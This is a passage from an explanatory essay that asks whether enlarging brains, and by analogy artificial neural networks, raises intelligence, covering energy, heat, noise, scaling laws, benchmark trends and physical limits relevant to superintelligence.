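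Fang's experiment fits the malfunction view's prediction that adding excitatory neurons without retuning the brain would upset its balance. The mice with the human gene are a counterexample to the strongest form of that view, because they gained neurons without matching changes to their other genes and still seemed to benefit.

### Early brain growth in autism

Some autistic children have unusually large brains early in life. Courchesne and colleagues (2011) examined the brains of a small number of boys who had died, and reported that the autistic boys had 67% more neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, than the others. Nearly all cortical neurons form before birth, so the surplus probably began then, either because more neurons formed than usual or because fewer died.

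A difference this large would be important if it were typical of autism, but a few brains are too small a sample to establish that. Autism varies widely, and many autistic people have brains of ordinary size. The boys also died young, so they may not be representative.

Later work supports the idea that unusual growth can begin early. Hazlett and colleagues (2017) scanned babies who had an autistic older sibling. In those later diagnosed with autism, the surface of the cortex had grown unusually fast during the first year, before the whole brain became enlarged. Mariani and colleagues (2015) grew organoids from the cells of autistic people with large heads and found that they produced too many inhibitory neurons. Fang's mice had too many excitatory neurons, so if both findings are relevant to autism, the balance between the two types may matter more than the total number. But organoids lack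 a body, senses and a normal blood supply, so they can't show how a child's brain would adjust.

Several studies in Pietschnig and colleagues' collection compared autistic people with others, so we can ask whether a larger brain goes with a higher IQ in autistic people too.

| Study | Correlation in comparison group | Correlation in autistic group |
|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, 2015 | 0.23 (366 people) | 0.04 (328) |
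| Williams and colleagues, 2020 | 0.31 (352) | 0.08 (302) |
| Yankowitz and colleagues, 2020, first sample | 0.38 (216) | 0.05 (240) |
| Yankowitz and colleagues, 2020, second sample | 0.35 (89) | 0.25 (86) |

The correlation was lower among autistic people in all four comparisons and close to zero in three of them. The first two studies are not independent because they used the same international collection of scans. Even so, the results suggest that whatever enlarges some autistic people's brains does not bring the small advantage that usually comes with a larger brain.

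These findings don't show that extra neurons cause autism. A single genetic change could both increase growth and alter how synapses work, and the altered synapses might cause the autism. The large brain would then be a sign of the condition, not its cause. The experiments with mice show that overproducing neurons can cause problems, but not how often it does so in children.

### Why a doubling is different

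Evidence from people suggests that small increases help slightly. Brain volume and test scores are positively associated across most of the normal range, with no sign that healthy people with larger brains do worse. Nave and colleagues found that the association weakened or disappeared among people with the smallest brains as well as those with the largest. Because this happened at both extremes, and few people were in either group, it isn't good evidence that scores peak at a certain brain size.

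A large increase in brain volume could have a large effect on test scores, even though volume explains only a small share of their variation. Volume explains little partly because human brains are so similar in size. By Nave and colleagues' figures, the standard deviation is only about 140 cm³, and each extra 100 cm³ goes with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations in test scores, or 2.1 IQ points. Doubling a brain of 1,400 cm³ would add ten standard deviations of volume. If the whole association were causal and stayed linear, that would raise IQ by about 29 points.

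There is no reason to trust the straight line that far. The table below compares it with two other curves that have the same slope at the present human size. On one, each doubling of size adds the same amount of ability. On the other, ability peaks at twice the present size and then declines.

| Brain volume | Gain on a straight line | Gain if each doubling counts equally | Gain if ability peaks at double |
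|---|---|---|---|
| 20% larger | 5.9 points | 5.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Twice as large | 29 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Three times as large | 59 points | 32 points | 0 points |

A brain 20% larger than average is two standard deviations above the mean, and few people have a larger one. At that size the curves differ by about half a point, while people with equally large brains differ by about 15 points. The last two curves differ by only a tenth of a point, although one rises forever and the other shows no gain from tripling the brain. We can therefore conclude from studies of ordinary people that a slightly larger brain probably helps, but we can hardly tell from them whether intelligence would keep growing, level off or decline in much larger brains.

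The animal experiments don't fill this gap. The guppies differed only modestly in brain size, and even a mouse with a greatly enlarged cortex has a tiny brain for a mammal, with short distances between neurons. Doubling a mouse's cortical neurons would still leave it with far fewer than many healthy mammals have, whereas doubling a human's 16 billion would give about 32 billion. That is roughly the highest count reported in any person and three times the average in the most recent study.

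## Do energy, heat and noise limit brain size?

The cells of a human brain with ten times the usual number of neurons would still need fuel, give off heat and sometimes fire by accident. Nobody can examine such a brain, but researchers have measured or calculated all three effects, so we can estimate when each would become a problem. Some of the limits apply only to animals that have to find their own food and give birth, while others apply to any brain made of neurons, even one that an engineer keeps alive with pumps.

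### What a neuron costs

The adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, argues that this is simply because it has so many neurons. She divided published measurements of how fast six species' brains use glucose, the sugar that fuels them, by her laboratory's neuron counts. From mouse to human, the number of neurons rises 1,213-fold, but glucose use per neuron varies by only 40%. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day.

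Six species is a small sample, and the result depends on the neuron counts. If the human cortex has 10.2 billion neurons instead of 16 billion, each one uses over 50% more energy than she calculated. The whole-brain average is more reliable, because even with the lower count of 67 billion neurons, energy use per human neuron would be within the range of the other five species.

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, proposes a different rule, that the brain's energy use rises as the 0.86 power of its volume. The two rules nearly agree for the tenfold brain, which would have 13.5 times the present volume and use 9.4 times the energy by Karbowski's rule.

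The table uses Herculano-Houzel's average. It assumes that the cortex and cerebellum grow together, that the present brain uses exactly a fifth of the body's energy, and that the rest of the body needs no more energy than it does now.

| Brain | Neurons | Brain's energy per day | Whole body's energy per day | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 86 billion | 516 kcal (25 watts) | 2,580 kcal | 20% |
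| Doubled | 172 billion | 1,032 kcal (50 watts) | 3,100 kcal | 33% |
| Tenfold | 860 billion | 5,160 kcal (250 watts) | 7,220 kcal | 71% |

A much larger brain may need too much energy. Hofman estimates that the human brain uses about 15 watts. At that rate, a brain ten times as large would use 150 watts, or about 3,100 kcal a day.

A brain twice the size would need the energy of one more modest meal a day. It would use 33% of the body's energy, which is not dangerous in itself, since a baby's brain uses an even larger share. A brain ten times the size would be harder to feed, because its owner would have to eat nearly three times as much as other people for life.

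The extra energy a larger brain needs also depends on where the new neurons go. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 16 kcal a day in the cortex but only about 1 kcal in the cerebellum, so the average of 6 kcal works only for brains with the usual proportions of each. For an elephant's brain, the average gives about 1,540 kcal a day, while the separate figures give about 310 kcal for the cortex and cerebellum together. Energy use seems to vary within the cortex too. An engineer would probably most want to enlarge the areas involved in memory and reasoning, and a study described in *The human brain's energy puzzle* (Dolan, 2023) found that these areas use significantly more energy than others.

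### Hours in the day

A wild primate can't eat all day, so the time it takes to find and chew food could limit its brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculate this limit by setting an animal's energy intake equal to its needs:

H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6N

H is the number of hours an animal feeds each day, M is its body mass in kilograms and N is its number of neurons in billions. The left side is the energy the animal takes in. On the right, the first term is the energy its body needs and the second is the energy its brain needs. Larger animals eat faster, but their energy needs rise more with size than their intake does, so a large body leaves less energy for the brain.

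Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and close to 10 at most. In the model, 8 hours of feeding can support at most 53 billion neurons, in an animal weighing 24 kg, and 10 hours can support at most 113 billion, in an animal weighing 64 kg. A raw diet could therefore support only about 30% more neurons than humans have now. According to the equation, a 70 kg person would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day with an ordinary brain, 11.5 hours with a doubled one and 29 hours with the tenfold brain.

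Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest and so provides more energy per hour of eating. They estimate that *Homo erectus*, with about 62 billion neurons, would have had to eat for more than 8 hours a day on a raw diet.

The numbers in the model are less certain than they look. The researchers calculated how fast primates take in energy by dividing each species' estimated energy needs by the hours it spends feeding. This method treats an animal that eats slowly because it has time to spare as if it could not eat faster. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* also objects that the data come from primates that eat mostly plants, and that the model ignores the meat and fat in the diet of early humans. National Geographic makes a similar point about gorillas,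 which have to feed longer than other apes because they eat a lot of leaves.

This dispute matters for human history but hardly for an enlarged brain today, because cooking and richer food would both raise the limit. If someone now spends an hour and a half a day eating, a person with a brain ten times as large could eat enough of the same food in a little over four hours. Digestion might become the limit instead, though doctors can also feed people intravenously.

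Energy may have limited our ancestors' brain size earlier in life, during development. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* considers three explanations of how mammals get enough energy for large brains and finds that none explains every group. For apes and humans, it favours the maternal energy hypothesis, which holds that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide while her offspring develops. Formula milk removes part of that limit, but only after birth.

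Yu, Karbowski and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement*, call the energy that neurons use the key constraint on brain size, whereas Hofman doubts that metabolism would stop the human brain from growing well beyond its present size. Both could be right, because evolution can stop enlarging a brain once the need for extra food reduces the number of offspring by more than the extra neurons increase it, long before the body becomes unable to supply the energy. Energy use also rises faster with volume in brains than in bodies. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calculates that a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy, compared with 31 times for a body.

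### What the energy pays for

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates how much energy neurons use to add up their inputs (computation) and to send the result to other neurons (communication). An earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends on how synapses are counted, because a synapse both delivers a signal and contributes to the next neuron's sum. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90%.

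Herculano-Houzel found that neurons in larger brains do not use more energy each, even though their axons are longer and communication takes so much energy. One explanation is that these neurons fire less often. She also suggests that weaker or sparser connections may keep energy use down. Either way, a neuron that sends fewer signals may contribute less. That would make ability level off as neurons are added, but it would not by itself make ability decline.

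The tenfold brain would need less energy if each neuron could run on less. Herculano-Houzel thinks neurons have little energy to spare, because the brain's glucose or oxygen use falls by only about 45% when an anaesthetic makes someone unconscious. This is suggestive, but the fall could result from the anaesthetic quietening the neurons rather than cause the loss of consciousness.

Faster signals would use more energy. According to Scientific American, an axon twice as thick uses twice the energy. By Balasubramanian's estimate of how speed increases with thickness, the tenfold brain would need axons about six times as thick to keep delays from growing, and each would use about six times the energy per millimetre. Axons with myelin would need less thickening, but preventing the added delays would still take more energy.

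### Getting rid of heat

Nearly all the energy a brain uses becomes heat. The tenfold brain would produce ten times as much heat as ours but have only about 5.7 times the surface area. If heat could escape only through the surface, each square centimetre would have to release nearly twice as much heat, and the middle of the brain could become dangerously hot.

But Hofman points out that blood does most of the cooling. Blood enters the brain slightly cooler than the tissue, absorbs heat in small vessels throughout the brain, and carries it away. A larger brain has more of these vessels, so its cooling can increase with its volume instead of its surface area. The tenfold brain would produce about a quarter less heat per gram than ours, because its energy use would increase less than its weight.

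An adult brain typically receives about 0.75 litres of blood a minute. If it produces 15 to 25 watts, the blood warms by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C on its way through. A brain that produced ten times as much heat would need roughly 7.5 litres a minute to keep that warming the same. A resting heart pumps only about 5 litres a minute to the entire body, so it would have to pump nearly 12 to supply both this brain and the rest of the body. A healthy heart can do that during exercise, but it would have to do so day and night. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to meet a higher demand, and notes that vessels take up only about 4% of the human brain's volume. An engineer could use a stronger pump or cool the blood before it reached the brain.

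In *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, Karbowski (2009) worked out the heat balance in more detail. When a neuron fires, sodium flows in, and pumps in its membrane use energy to push the sodium back out. His model calculates the heat from this pumping and compares it with the heat that escapes through the scalp and in the blood. He found that blood flow is not enough to cool the deep parts of very small brains, because small brains use more energy per gram. A mouse's brain uses nearly three times as much glucose per gram as a human's.

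In the model, very thin fibres would also overheat the brain. For a given volume of fibres, halving their thickness doubles the area of membrane, so more sodium leaks in and the pumps have to work harder. But under normal conditions, real fibres are on average at least ten times as thick as the model's minimum. Karbowski leaves out heat from some other chemical reactions, but the margin is so large that mammals' brains are probably not close to this limit.

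The best available estimate of when heat would limit a larger human brain gives only a lower bound. Hofman, citing the analysis by Cochrane and colleagues, says that heat and metabolism alone are unlikely to constrain the brain until it is at least ten times its present size, but he doesn't explain how they arrived at this figure. The figure also refers to size, and a primate brain with ten times the volume would have only about 7.7 times as many neurons. Ten times as many neurons would require 13.5 times the volume, which is just beyond the range the estimate covers. Heat might still not be a serious problem at that size, but we can't rule it out from this estimate.

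### Neurons that fire by accident

If neurons and axons could be much smaller, a brain could hold more of them without becoming wider or slowing its signals. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains why random noise prevents them from being that small. Neurons produce pulses with ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in the membrane. The channels are so small that ordinary heat vibrations can flip them open or closed. A change in voltage makes a channel more likely to open but doesn't guarantee that it will. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but take more energy to operate.

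In a thick axon, the errors of many channels average out. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being open at any moment. Of 10,000 channels, about 100 will be open, give or take 10. Of 100 channels, about one will be open, give or take one, so the number can double or fall to zero by chance. A single open channel also changes the voltage more in a thin axon than in a thick one. If the axon is thin enough, one accidental opening can set off a pulse when the neuron hasn't sent one.

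Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Hofman reports an estimate by Wang and colleagues that the energy supply can support an average of only about 7 pulses a second per axon in the neocortex, so an axon firing by accident six times a second would use nearly all of its share of energy on accidental pulses.

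Laughlin's minimum width is not a sharp limit, since Karbowski gives the width of the thinnest known axons as 100 nanometres, which is below it. Some axons may tolerate the noise, or the noise may depend on channel details that vary between neurons. But as fibres got thinner, noise would become a problem well before overheating did, because Karbowski's heat limit allows far thinner fibres.

Thinner axons would not save much space. Karbowski uses an average width of about 300 nanometres for axons in grey matter and assumes that axons and dendrites each fill about a third of it. If every axon shrank to between 150 and 200 nanometres and nothing else changed, the grey matter would need 19 to 25% less space. The same volume could then hold about 23 to 33% more neurons, far fewer than ten times as many.

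Fibre length also affects brain size. Grey parrots have about three times as many neurons per gram of brain as humans, probably in part because their fibres are shorter. At a parrot's density, a brain with 860 billion neurons would weigh less than 5 kg. But a parrot's brain weighs 9 g, and nobody knows whether a brain 500 times as heavy could connect its neurons with fibres that short.

Noise therefore limits how densely neurons can be packed, but not how many a brain can have. A new axon of ordinary width is as reliable as the existing ones, however many there are. Extra copies of a neuron can even average out some of the noise. But adding neurons indirectly lengthens delays, because a brain that can't become much denser has to become wider.

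### Which limits could be lifted?

| Limit | When it would matter | What could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding time on raw food | above about 113 billion neurons | cooking or richer food |
| Birth and the mother's energy supply | at or near the present size | surgery, formula milk, growth outside the womb |
| Eating and digestion | unknown, but probably before ten times the neurons | feeding into the bloodstream |
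| Heat removal | probably not below ten times the present volume | a stronger pump or cooler blood |
| Energy use per neuron | at every size | different cells or materials |
| Ion-channel noise | whenever axons are thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres | different channels or another kind of wire |

The first two limits matter little for a brain that an engineer feeds and grows. A person with the tenfold brain would have practical problems with digestion and heat, because an ordinary gut and heart would struggle to support it. These problems would be easier to solve for a brain outside a body.

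Energy use and noise don't set a maximum number of neurons. In a larger brain of the same design, each added neuron would need roughly the same energy as the others, and noise would impose the same minimum axon width. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron uses about 100 million times as much energy to compute as the theoretical minimum. Getting much closer to that minimum would require replacing neurons with something else.

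## Do the limits of brains apply to artificial networks?

Artificial neural networks are programs made of many simple units, each of which adds up numbers from other units and passes on a result. They can already do some of the work that brains do. Some people argue that brains became more capable as they evolved to be larger, so larger networks should eventually reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. Others argue that brains ran into limits, so networks will too. Both sides assume that size affects networks the way it affects brains, and it is hard even to compare their sizes.

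### Parameters and synapses

Researchers usually measure a network's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most parameters are the strengths of connections between units, so a parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron. Llama 3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. That is far fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain, but comparing it with the brain's 86 billion neurons makes the network look nearly five times as large as the brain.

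In a 2022 blog post, Beren estimated how many parameters a brain would have if each synapse counted as one. The main type of cortical neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. At 1,000 each, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would have 16 trillion synapses. The cerebellum has far more neurons, but most of them make only about five synapses, so it adds a trillion at most. Beren's total for the whole brain is 10 to 30 trillion. Wolfram puts it at perhaps 100 trillion. By these figures, a human brain has 25 to 250 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B. If the brain with 860 billion neurons followed the primate rule, it would have about 13.5 times as many synapses as ours, or at least 135 trillion.

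A synapse and a parameter are not interchangeable, though. Synapses are noisy and probably store only a few bits each, but they can change on several timescales, while ordinary parameters are fixed once training ends. Their relative value seems to depend on the task. Beren notes that Whisper, a speech recogniser with 1.2 billion parameters, transcribes speech almost as accurately as people do, while the part of the cortex that handles hearing has perhaps a trillion synapses. This suggests that a network can match people at a particular task with far fewer parameters than people have synapses, but it doesn't show that one parameter is equivalent to hundreds of synapses, because that part of the cortex does much more than transcribe speech.

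### What a scaling law predicts

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one, called a token. A scaling law describes how the prediction error falls as the network and its training data grow. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, restate the best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022. In the usual notation it is:

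L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that remains however good the network gets, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data.

Other researchers later corrected the constants that Hoffmann's team fitted, but round numbers are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose the floor is 1.8, the other two terms start at 0.2 each, and both exponents are 0.3. Multiplying N or D by ten then halves the term that contains it.

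| Change | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 times the parameters | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 100 times the parameters | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| 10 times the parameters and data | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 10 times the parameters, a tenth of the data | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.30 |

Adding parameters alone brings smaller and smaller gains and can never reduce the error below 2.00. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, a total known as training compute, so the first and last rows use the same amount. Yet the larger network in the last row does worse than the original. For a fixed amount of compute, there is a best size, and ability declines beyond it because larger networks get too little training. The best size therefore increases with more compute.

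A person with the 860-billion-neuron brain would be closest to the second row, because a larger brain doesn't make a life longer. Beren calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night for 80 years, would read about 10 billion words. According to Wolfram, a network can store a few times as many tokens as it has parameters. At that rate, 100 trillion connections could store those words tens of thousands of times over, so more connections would hardly help anyone remember what they had read.

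Beren doubts that brains follow the same scaling law as networks. A small monkey probably takes in about as much visual data as a person, yet the visual cortex kept growing in our ancestors, which would have been wasteful if lack of data were holding brains back. People also choose what to look at and try things out, so they may learn more from each hour than a network learns from a random sample of text. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't use either to estimate how much a larger brain would gain from the same experience.

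### Prediction error and ability

A lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean greater intelligence. The error is averaged over all the tokens in a text, most of which take little thought to predict. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one inspired step, a single token, and a better network gives that token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The better network would usually find the step, while the other almost never would, but its average error would be only 0.0045 lower on the scale in the table. Learning how people lay out addresses could lower the error by more than that. Predicting well can also mean copying mistakes, so a network that perfectly predicted a beginner's chess moves would play like a beginner.

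Small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. A system that makes a mistake on 2% of steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 13% of the time. If it makes a mistake on only 1% of steps, it will succeed about 37% of the time. Ability could therefore rise steeply while prediction error levels off. Wolfram observes that networks seem to have passed one threshold of capability after another as they grew, which is at least consistent with this.

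### How much of the progress came from size?

To find out what size contributes, we need to compare test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), scores 162. The data do not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has already followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

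Some pairs of models in the index differ mainly in size, while others have the same size but different training.

| Comparison | First score | Second score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | 115.4 | 125.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters | 125.5 | 129.0 | 3.5 |
| Meta's 70-billion-parameter models of July 2023 and December 2024 | 113.6 | 127.4 | 13.9 |
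| Qwen3-235B without and with reasoning | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 137.6 | 150.0 | 12.4 |

Size clearly helps, but it seems to help less in larger models. The first step adds about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, and the second adds about 5. The scores are uncertain, though, and the 8-billion-parameter model's could be anywhere from 104 to 121, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

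Meta's models also improved by almost 14 points in 17 months without adding parameters, though some of that gain may have come from more training data instead of better methods. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, released in April 2026, scores 145, 16 points above Llama 3.1-405B.

Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. The Qwen3 pair comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because the two versions have the same number of parameters and came out on the same day. The reasoning version scores nearly 6 points higher.

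Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. Pre-training teaches a model to predict huge amounts of text, and post-training then improves it in other ways, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new ways of training reasoning models made it possible to match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data.

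This doesn't mean that added size had stopped helping. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for its pre-training compute. But other methods produced larger gains for less money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to do post-training at that scale.

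Across the whole index, the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning and 14 points a year among reasoning models. But Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also reflects any other improvements in that period. Its earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning probably explains much of the faster progress, but the timing suggests it isn't the only cause.

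Mertens and colleagues give the strongest evidence that scale matters. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that ten times the training compute multiplied a model's odds of answering a question correctly by about 2.2. For example, a score of 50% would become 69%, and 90% would become 95%. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2-70B and GPT-4.5, enough by their estimate to account for the entire improvement.

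Their result conflicts with GPT-5 less than it seems to. Training compute depends on both parameters and data, so it can rise a lot without the network growing much. They also left out ten reasoning models, and say that frontier progress depends less on scale when those are included. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Even in their data, compute seems to help less at larger scales. Among models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute tripled the odds of a correct answer in the smaller half of the sample but raised them by only about 60% in the larger half.

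Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because a better method may save more compute in a large network than in a small one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that Meta's models needed five to eight times less compute each year to reach the same level, but assumes the saving doesn't depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests that kind of assumption and finds that the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Improvements used together can also save less compute than the product of their separate savings.

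Two papers suggest that size improves some aspects of reasoning more than others. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one family of models on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problem. Each added parameter increased capability by less than the one before, and larger models did not consistently give shorter answers. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared models with an ideal reasoner, which gives each possible explanation exactly as much weight as the evidence supports. Larger models gave more correct answers but did not weigh the explanations any more like the ideal reasoner. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in this weighing.

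### Which of the brain's limits disappear?

Signal delay is much less of a problem for a single chip than for a brain. Signals in a computer can travel at close to the speed of light, about 3 million times as fast as in the brain's fast axons. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) compares systems by dividing the time a signal takes to cross them by the time one basic operation takes. He gets a ratio of about 1 for a human brain and 0.001 to 0.01 for a microprocessor of the time. His brain figure assumes that signals travel at 100 metres a second, but most axons are far slower. With the 25-millisecond crossing between the temporal lobes, the ratio would be about 25, or about 60 in the tenfold brain.

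A brain's energy supply is limited by what the animal eats and, before birth, by what its mother eats. An artificial network runs on electricity, so its developers can use as much energy as they can buy and the grid can deliver.

Heat is still a problem, but machines can tolerate higher temperatures and use stronger cooling. Sandberg calculates how large a solid ball can be if it loses heat only by radiating it into empty space from its surface. By his formula, a ball that produced as much heat per litre as a brain could be up to about 22 cm wide at body temperature. At 600 kelvin (about 330 °C), his more cautious limit for molecular machinery, it could be up to about 3 metres wide. Blood and pumped coolant can also carry heat away from the middle, so neither brains nor computers rely on radiation alone.

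Random noise sets a minimum width for axons, but engineers have better ways of controlling noise in a computer. A stored bit can flip if heat pushes it over an energy barrier, and raising the barrier makes this exponentially rarer. Doubling the barrier from 20 to 40 times the typical energy of heat vibrations cuts the chance of a flip each time heat jostles the bit from about two in a billion to about four in a billion billion. Computers can also use extra stored bits to detect and correct errors.

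Skulls and childbirth don't limit the size of artificial networks. The malfunction view describes a real danger for them, but engineers have a well-known remedy, which is to retune a network as they enlarge it. For example, they often start with weaker connections when each unit has more inputs, much like the correction needed in May's model.

### What limits any large system

Delay is still a problem for a system with faster signals than a brain if the system is also much wider or runs much faster. Light takes over 3 microseconds to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. A processor that completes an operation every nanosecond could do more than 3,000 operations in that time, so by Sandberg's measure the data centre is far more spread out than a brain.

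This creates a trade-off between speed and size. Sandberg calculates that a mind working like a human's at normal speed could extend over at most 30,000 km before signals travelling at the speed of light took too long to keep its parts synchronized. A mind running 1,000 times as fast could extend over only 30 km, and one running a million times as fast over only 30 metres. Heat makes the trade-off worse, because spreading a system out makes it easier to cool but lengthens its signal delays.

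Large computers can use the same solution as large brains. Sandberg points out that people react quickly because small, fast parts of the brain handle most tasks, and slower systems become involved only when necessary. He conjectures that a much larger mind could have more such levels and still act as a single mind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post on very large computers, similarly argues that whether a delay is too long depends on what the system has to do.

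The parts of a large system also have to work together. Linking every processor to every other would take far too many connections, as it would with neurons, so engineers limit which processors communicate directly.

Failures also become more frequent as systems grow. If each processor breaks down once every three years on average, a system of 100,000 will have a breakdown about every 16 minutes. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster of computers had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to use several. He named fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when parts fail, as a priority for the next tenfold increase. These are expensive engineering problems, but nothing in his account suggests a fixed maximum size.

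Data may be a more serious limit. The possible bottlenecks Epoch AI lists include high-quality text and post-training environments, where a model practises tasks and gets feedback. An enlarged brain would have a similar problem if its eyes sent no more information than before. But developers can run many copies of a network at once and train a single model on what all of them did, whereas a brain learns only from its own lifetime of experience and what other people can teach it.

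Sandberg adds that software and mathematical limits could be harder to overcome than physical ones. Some problems take so many steps that even a planet-sized computer couldn't finish them, and an enormous computer is of little use to people who don't know how to program it.

### Does scale lead to superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines could surpass us partly because their components are faster than neurons, their signals travel faster, and engineers can keep adding more components. The physics supports him on all three points. But fast hardware only makes superintelligence possible, and someone still has to work out how to use it to think well.

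Much of the recent progress came from changes other than adding parameters, which weakens the idea that more parameters would be enough. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's argument, because reasoning and practice also depend on fast hardware. For example, a reasoning model can work through many pages of steps while a person reads the question. His argument therefore doesn't require the largest network to be the most capable.

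If hardware is so fast, developers might do better to run many ordinary-sized minds quickly than to build one enormous mind. One participant in an online exchange about this replied that one human would do better at science than any number of chimpanzees working together, however fast they thought. A brain three times the size of ours might likewise outdo any number of fast human brains.

The other participant answered that the decisive change between chimpanzees and humans was language, which lets people inherit what others have worked out. Larger brains may have helped language to evolve, but that happened once, and enlarging brains again might not bring anything as important.

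The chimpanzee comparison shows that speed and numbers can't always make up for a missing ability, but humans differ from chimpanzees in more than size, so it doesn't show that tripling a human brain would add a new ability. Evidence from current AI systems is mixed. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 mini 146 and GPT-5 nano 141, so if the names reflect their sizes, larger models still have an advantage within one generation. Yet the Qwen results show that extra reasoning can produce a similar gain without increasing a model's size. A direct test would compare how many problems one large model and a team of small ones could solve with the same total compute, using problems new to all of them.

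François Chollet, an AI researcher, doubts that a bigger brain or network could become superintelligent by itself. He thinks that what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture as well as its internal workings. Current AI systems fit this view fairly well, since they learned from text that people wrote and now improve partly through practice in environments that people build. But developers can improve a machine's surroundings too, for example by connecting it to laboratories or letting it run its own experiments. If intelligence depends on surroundings, progress may be slower than expected from the hardware alone, but it doesn't have to stop near the human level.

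The writer Kevin Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many different abilities, so it can't be ranked on a single scale with superintelligence above humans. The success of Epoch AI's index is some evidence against this, because one number could hardly summarise so many tests if the abilities behind them were unrelated. But a single number also hides differences in what models do well. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model for programmers, scores 96, while LLaMA-33B, an older general model of the same size, scores 107. DeepSeek Coder may still be better at programming, since models score higher on the index when they do well across a broad range of tests.

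Even if Kelly is right, a machine could surpass people at most of the abilities that matter to them. Calculators have been far better than us at arithmetic for decades, and we can tell that without a general scale of intelligence. A system that far ahead of us in science, engineering and persuasion would have most of the effects people expect from superintelligence, even if it were worse than a child at something else.
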